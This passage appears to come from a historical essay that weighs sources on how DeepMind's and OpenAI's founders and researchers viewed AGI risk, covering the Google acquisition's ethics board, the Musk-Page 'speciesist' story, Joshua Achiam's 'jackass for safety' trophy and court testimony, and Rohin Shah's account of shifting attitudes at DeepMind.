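When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for a ban on military use and a board to oversee the safety of their work. Facebook had offered more money, but by Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google also credibly promised the computing power that DeepMind needed. Hassabis's choice of the lower offer is therefore better evidence of how seriously he took AGI than of how much money he would have given up for safety.

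Hodson reported on the oversight arrangement in 2019, long before Hassabis spoke to Mallaby. According to Hodson's sources, DeepMind and Google signed an agreement before the sale that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind created. Hodson described it before anyone knew that OpenAI would overtake DeepMind, so Hassabis cannot have made up this concern to explain the later race. But one of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board, so they may have wanted to keep Google from controlling AGI partly in order to control it themselves.

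DeepMind's attempt at outside oversight went badly. In August 2015 it held a safety board meeting at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and both soon backed OpenAI. According to Mallaby, they came as invited guests and betrayed Hassabis by exploiting what they learned about DeepMind's plans.

The founders' emails support only part of that accusation. Altman suggested a new AI lab to Musk on 25 May 2015, and Musk replied the same night that it was "Probably worth a conversation". By late June, Musk had agreed to Altman's outline. He was therefore already planning a rival when he came to the August meeting, which would explain Hassabis's anger. But Musk can't have got the idea from what he heard there. The emails also don't show that Hoffman knew of the plan in August.

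Hassabis had hoped to gather elite scientists in a secluded research centre, where they would concentrate on creating a safe superintelligence together. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project and calls it a "singleton" scenario, because one project would reach the goal without competitors.

The argument for a single AGI project is that its members could delay a dangerous experiment for a year without worrying that a more careless rival would run it first. The argument against it is that nobody else would be strong enough to stop them if they were wrong or abused their power. Musk feared this would happen if Hassabis won the race to AGI, and he accused DeepMind of wanting "one mind to rule the world". Hassabis was apparently more afraid of the race itself. Both thought AGI was powerful enough for this disagreement to matter.

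A single project would also have required the others to join, and founders who wanted to run their own labs were unlikely to accept a junior role in someone else's. Hassabis does not seem to have offered to work under Altman or Musk. OpenAI later promised to stop competing with a careful rival, which had the same purpose as a single project, but OpenAI would judge which rivals were careful.

For years after the sale, DeepMind's leaders also sought more independence from Google. Mallaby describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, around 2017, and describes Suleyman as the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended negotiations with DeepMind's founders, who had sought a legal structure like those of non-profit groups because they believed a single company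 should not control such powerful AI.

The Journal also reported that managers had told employees about the plan at a 2017 retreat in Scotland. DeepMind's several hundred employees had therefore heard their leaders treat control of AGI as a practical problem. Some may have liked the plan because they feared concentrated power, and others because they wanted less interference from Google. There is no record of how many held either view, or how many thought AGI was too distant for the matter to be urgent.

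Mallaby's account suggests that the labs disagreed about how to build AGI. He writes that Hassabis and his colleagues "disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering-led" and regarded it as brute force without intelligence. At OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman had argued since 2017 that larger experiments were the main route to progress. Someone at DeepMind who thought scaling was crude might have expected AGI to take longer than someone at OpenAI did. But Legg, who was also at DeepMind, expected AGI by the late 2020s, so the company's research style is a poor guide to any one person's timeline.

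Mallaby also repeats an exchange between Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hinton said, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

In a conversation that The New Yorker printed in November 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, feared that governments would misuse AI, but he kept working on it anyway. The article predates ChatGPT, so it does not rely on later memory, and it shows that continuing to build AI did not mean a researcher was unworried. Hinton also expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, which was 55 years away, so his 2023 recollection that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years off or even longer seems accurate.

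### Musk's story about Larry Page

Musk often explains the origin of OpenAI with a story about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In the version Fortune (2023) reported, Musk used to stay at Page's house and talk to him about AI safety. Musk said Page "did not care", or at least did not at the time, and once called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. The word suggests that preferring humans to intelligent machines is a prejudice, like racism.

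The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) described an argument between Musk and Page in front of guests at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Many guests seemed stunned or amused, and considered it another of the esoteric debates common at Silicon Valley parties. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heard the men argue at a party, had already reported in a 2017 book that Page accused Musk of being "speciesist". Page probably did say it, since a witness other than Musk reported it years before Musk sued OpenAI.

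The remark's role in the founding of OpenAI is more doubtful. Musk called the insult "the last straw" and told an interviewer that OpenAI existed because of his discussions with Page. But Musk and Altman had already been discussing a lab for more than a month before the party in July 2015. That timing doesn't fit the claim that the quarrel started the project, though the insult could have strengthened Musk's resolve, and earlier talks with Page could have worried him. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost to Google. According to Mallaby, he was still bitter a year later.

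The story is also weak evidence of what Google's researchers believed. Page, who ran the company, may have thought that intelligent machines replacing people would be a natural step in evolution, but many of the researchers may never have heard of the argument. He may also have said something more extreme at a party than he would have defended later.

### A jackass for safety

Achiam also testified about a meeting in February 2018, when Musk spoke to OpenAI's staff as he was leaving the organisation. His testimony is a rare account of an ordinary researcher's opinion. Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017 and became a full-time safety researcher that December.

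Lopatto and Field reported that, by Achiam's account, Musk said he was leaving because of a conflict of interest, as Tesla would be hiring from the same pool of researchers. Musk also showed a general lack of confidence in OpenAI's path and worried about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first. Achiam thought Musk sounded as if he wanted to race. Achiam challenged him in front of 50 or 60 people because the proposal seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless", and testified that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass".

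Musk remembered it differently, though the reports of his testimony do not quite agree. Lopatto wrote that Musk denied ever calling anyone a jackass and said he might have used a friendlier phrase like "don't be a jackass". WIRED's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* quoted him as saying "it's possible" that he had called an employee a jackass at some point. He said he had not meant to cause offence, and that strong language sometimes gets people "out of their comfort zone" when things are going in the wrong direction.

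Achiam's colleagues Dario Amodei and David Luan marked the occasion by giving him a trophy, a small golden statue of the back half of a donkey with the words "Joshua Achiam, never stop being a jackass for safety". OpenAI's lawyers brought it to court in May 2026 and showed it to the judge, but in the end did not try to show it to the jury.

Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, so a story in which he had insulted someone for raising safety concerns could damage his case. Achiam worked for OpenAI when he gave evidence, and he testified that he had sold at least $10 million of its shares and still owned tens of millions of dollars' worth. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reported that he left the company that July.

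Musk's concession that he might have used the word went against his own interest, which makes it more believable than a flat denial would have been. Achiam's version also fits the founders' emails, in which Musk repeatedly worried that DeepMind would win. The emails make it plausible that Musk urged OpenAI to move faster, but they don't show whether he said anything reckless, since he could have wanted to beat DeepMind and still planned to be careful. Each side had accused the other of carelessness long before the lawsuit. Two years after the meeting, Musk wrote publicly that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high".

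The trophy is the best physical evidence. Nobody could have made it for the trial, because Altman discussed it with the Wall Street Journal in 2023, before Musk sued. He joked that "this is the stuff that culture gets made out of". But the trophy doesn't prove Musk's exact words, since Amodei and Luan could have ordered the same statue with the same inscription if he had said "don't be a jackass".

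Several publications confirmed what Achiam said in court, but they all rely on his testimony, so they don't confirm the events of 2018. The American Bazaar (2026) gave the same number of people at the meeting, and *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reported that Achiam had questioned Musk's commitment to AI safety. Independent confirmation would have to come from someone else at the meeting who described it without having heard his version. With 50 or 60 people there, such witnesses should exist, and Achiam took a considerable risk if he invented a scene that so many others could deny.

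The story is limited evidence about staff opinion. It shows that one safety researcher, two months into the job, believed racing to AGI was dangerous firmly enough to tell a billionaire donor so, though this was easier because the donor was leaving that day. The trophy shows that two colleagues, Amodei and Luan, admired him for it. Amodei worked on safety, but Luan worked in engineering, so the admiration was not confined to the safety team.

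They were only three people in an organisation of 50 or 60. The others may have agreed with Achiam, agreed with Musk, or wanted the meeting to end. Even the two who bought the trophy may have been celebrating his courage more than his argument. Achiam said it mattered to him because his colleagues agreed that it was important to stand up for principles and to stand up to "very powerful people like Elon". Colleagues could admire that stand without expecting AGI soon or fearing extinction.

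An earlier statement is evidence that Achiam did not invent this concern for the trial. In November 2023, while defending Altman on Twitter, Achiam (2023) disclosed his financial interest in OpenAI and recalled that in 2019 he had been a strong "No" in any discussion of commercialising AI. He said he had been extremely worried about what the incentives would do to the company, and had thought researchers should remove most of the risk from AGI before almost any use of it. Admitting that he had opposed his employer's strategy was partly against his interest, but it also made his defence of Altman more persuasive, because he could present himself as a former sceptic.

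### How attitudes changed at DeepMind

Rohin Shah gave a less dramatic account of DeepMind in a 2023 interview, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. His account may be more useful for understanding ordinary researchers, because he described several groups of colleagues rather than a single confrontation.

Some of Shah's colleagues had long been concerned about existential risk. Many of them had expected AI progress to accelerate, but felt more urgency when they saw it happen. Others had regarded DeepMind as a place to do "nice, cool, interesting work in machine learning" and had not thought much about AGI. By 2023, the idea that they might build it soon felt much more real to them, and they were more willing to listen to arguments about risk. A third group was confused by the strong reactions, since they thought recent developments had been obviously predictable from what people had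 seen a year or two earlier. Shah felt some of this confusion himself.

His description of the second group is the most informative. DeepMind's founders had made AGI the company's purpose in 2010, yet twelve years later some of its researchers still gave it little thought. Many of them may have had no settled view on how far away AGI was or whether it would be safe, and a survey that made them choose a date would have missed this.

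Shah worked on safety and called the change in his colleagues "fairly vindicating", so he had a reason to notice people who were coming to agree with him. Hindsight bias may also have affected the third group. A researcher who felt in 2023 that ChatGPT's success had been obvious might have been much less sure in 2021. Readers could check such memories against forecasts written before the release, but few researchers published any.

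Shah, however, spoke soon after the change, had no stake in a lawsuit, and did not exaggerate his colleagues' foresight. His account also agrees with Hilton's description of OpenAI in August 2022, where capabilities researchers ranged from doubters to supporters of safety work. The two men worked at different labs, and Hilton spoke before ChatGPT's release while Shah spoke after it. Shah warned that DeepMind was too large and diverse for him to have a good picture of all the ways opinion had changed, and he did not estimate the size of any group.
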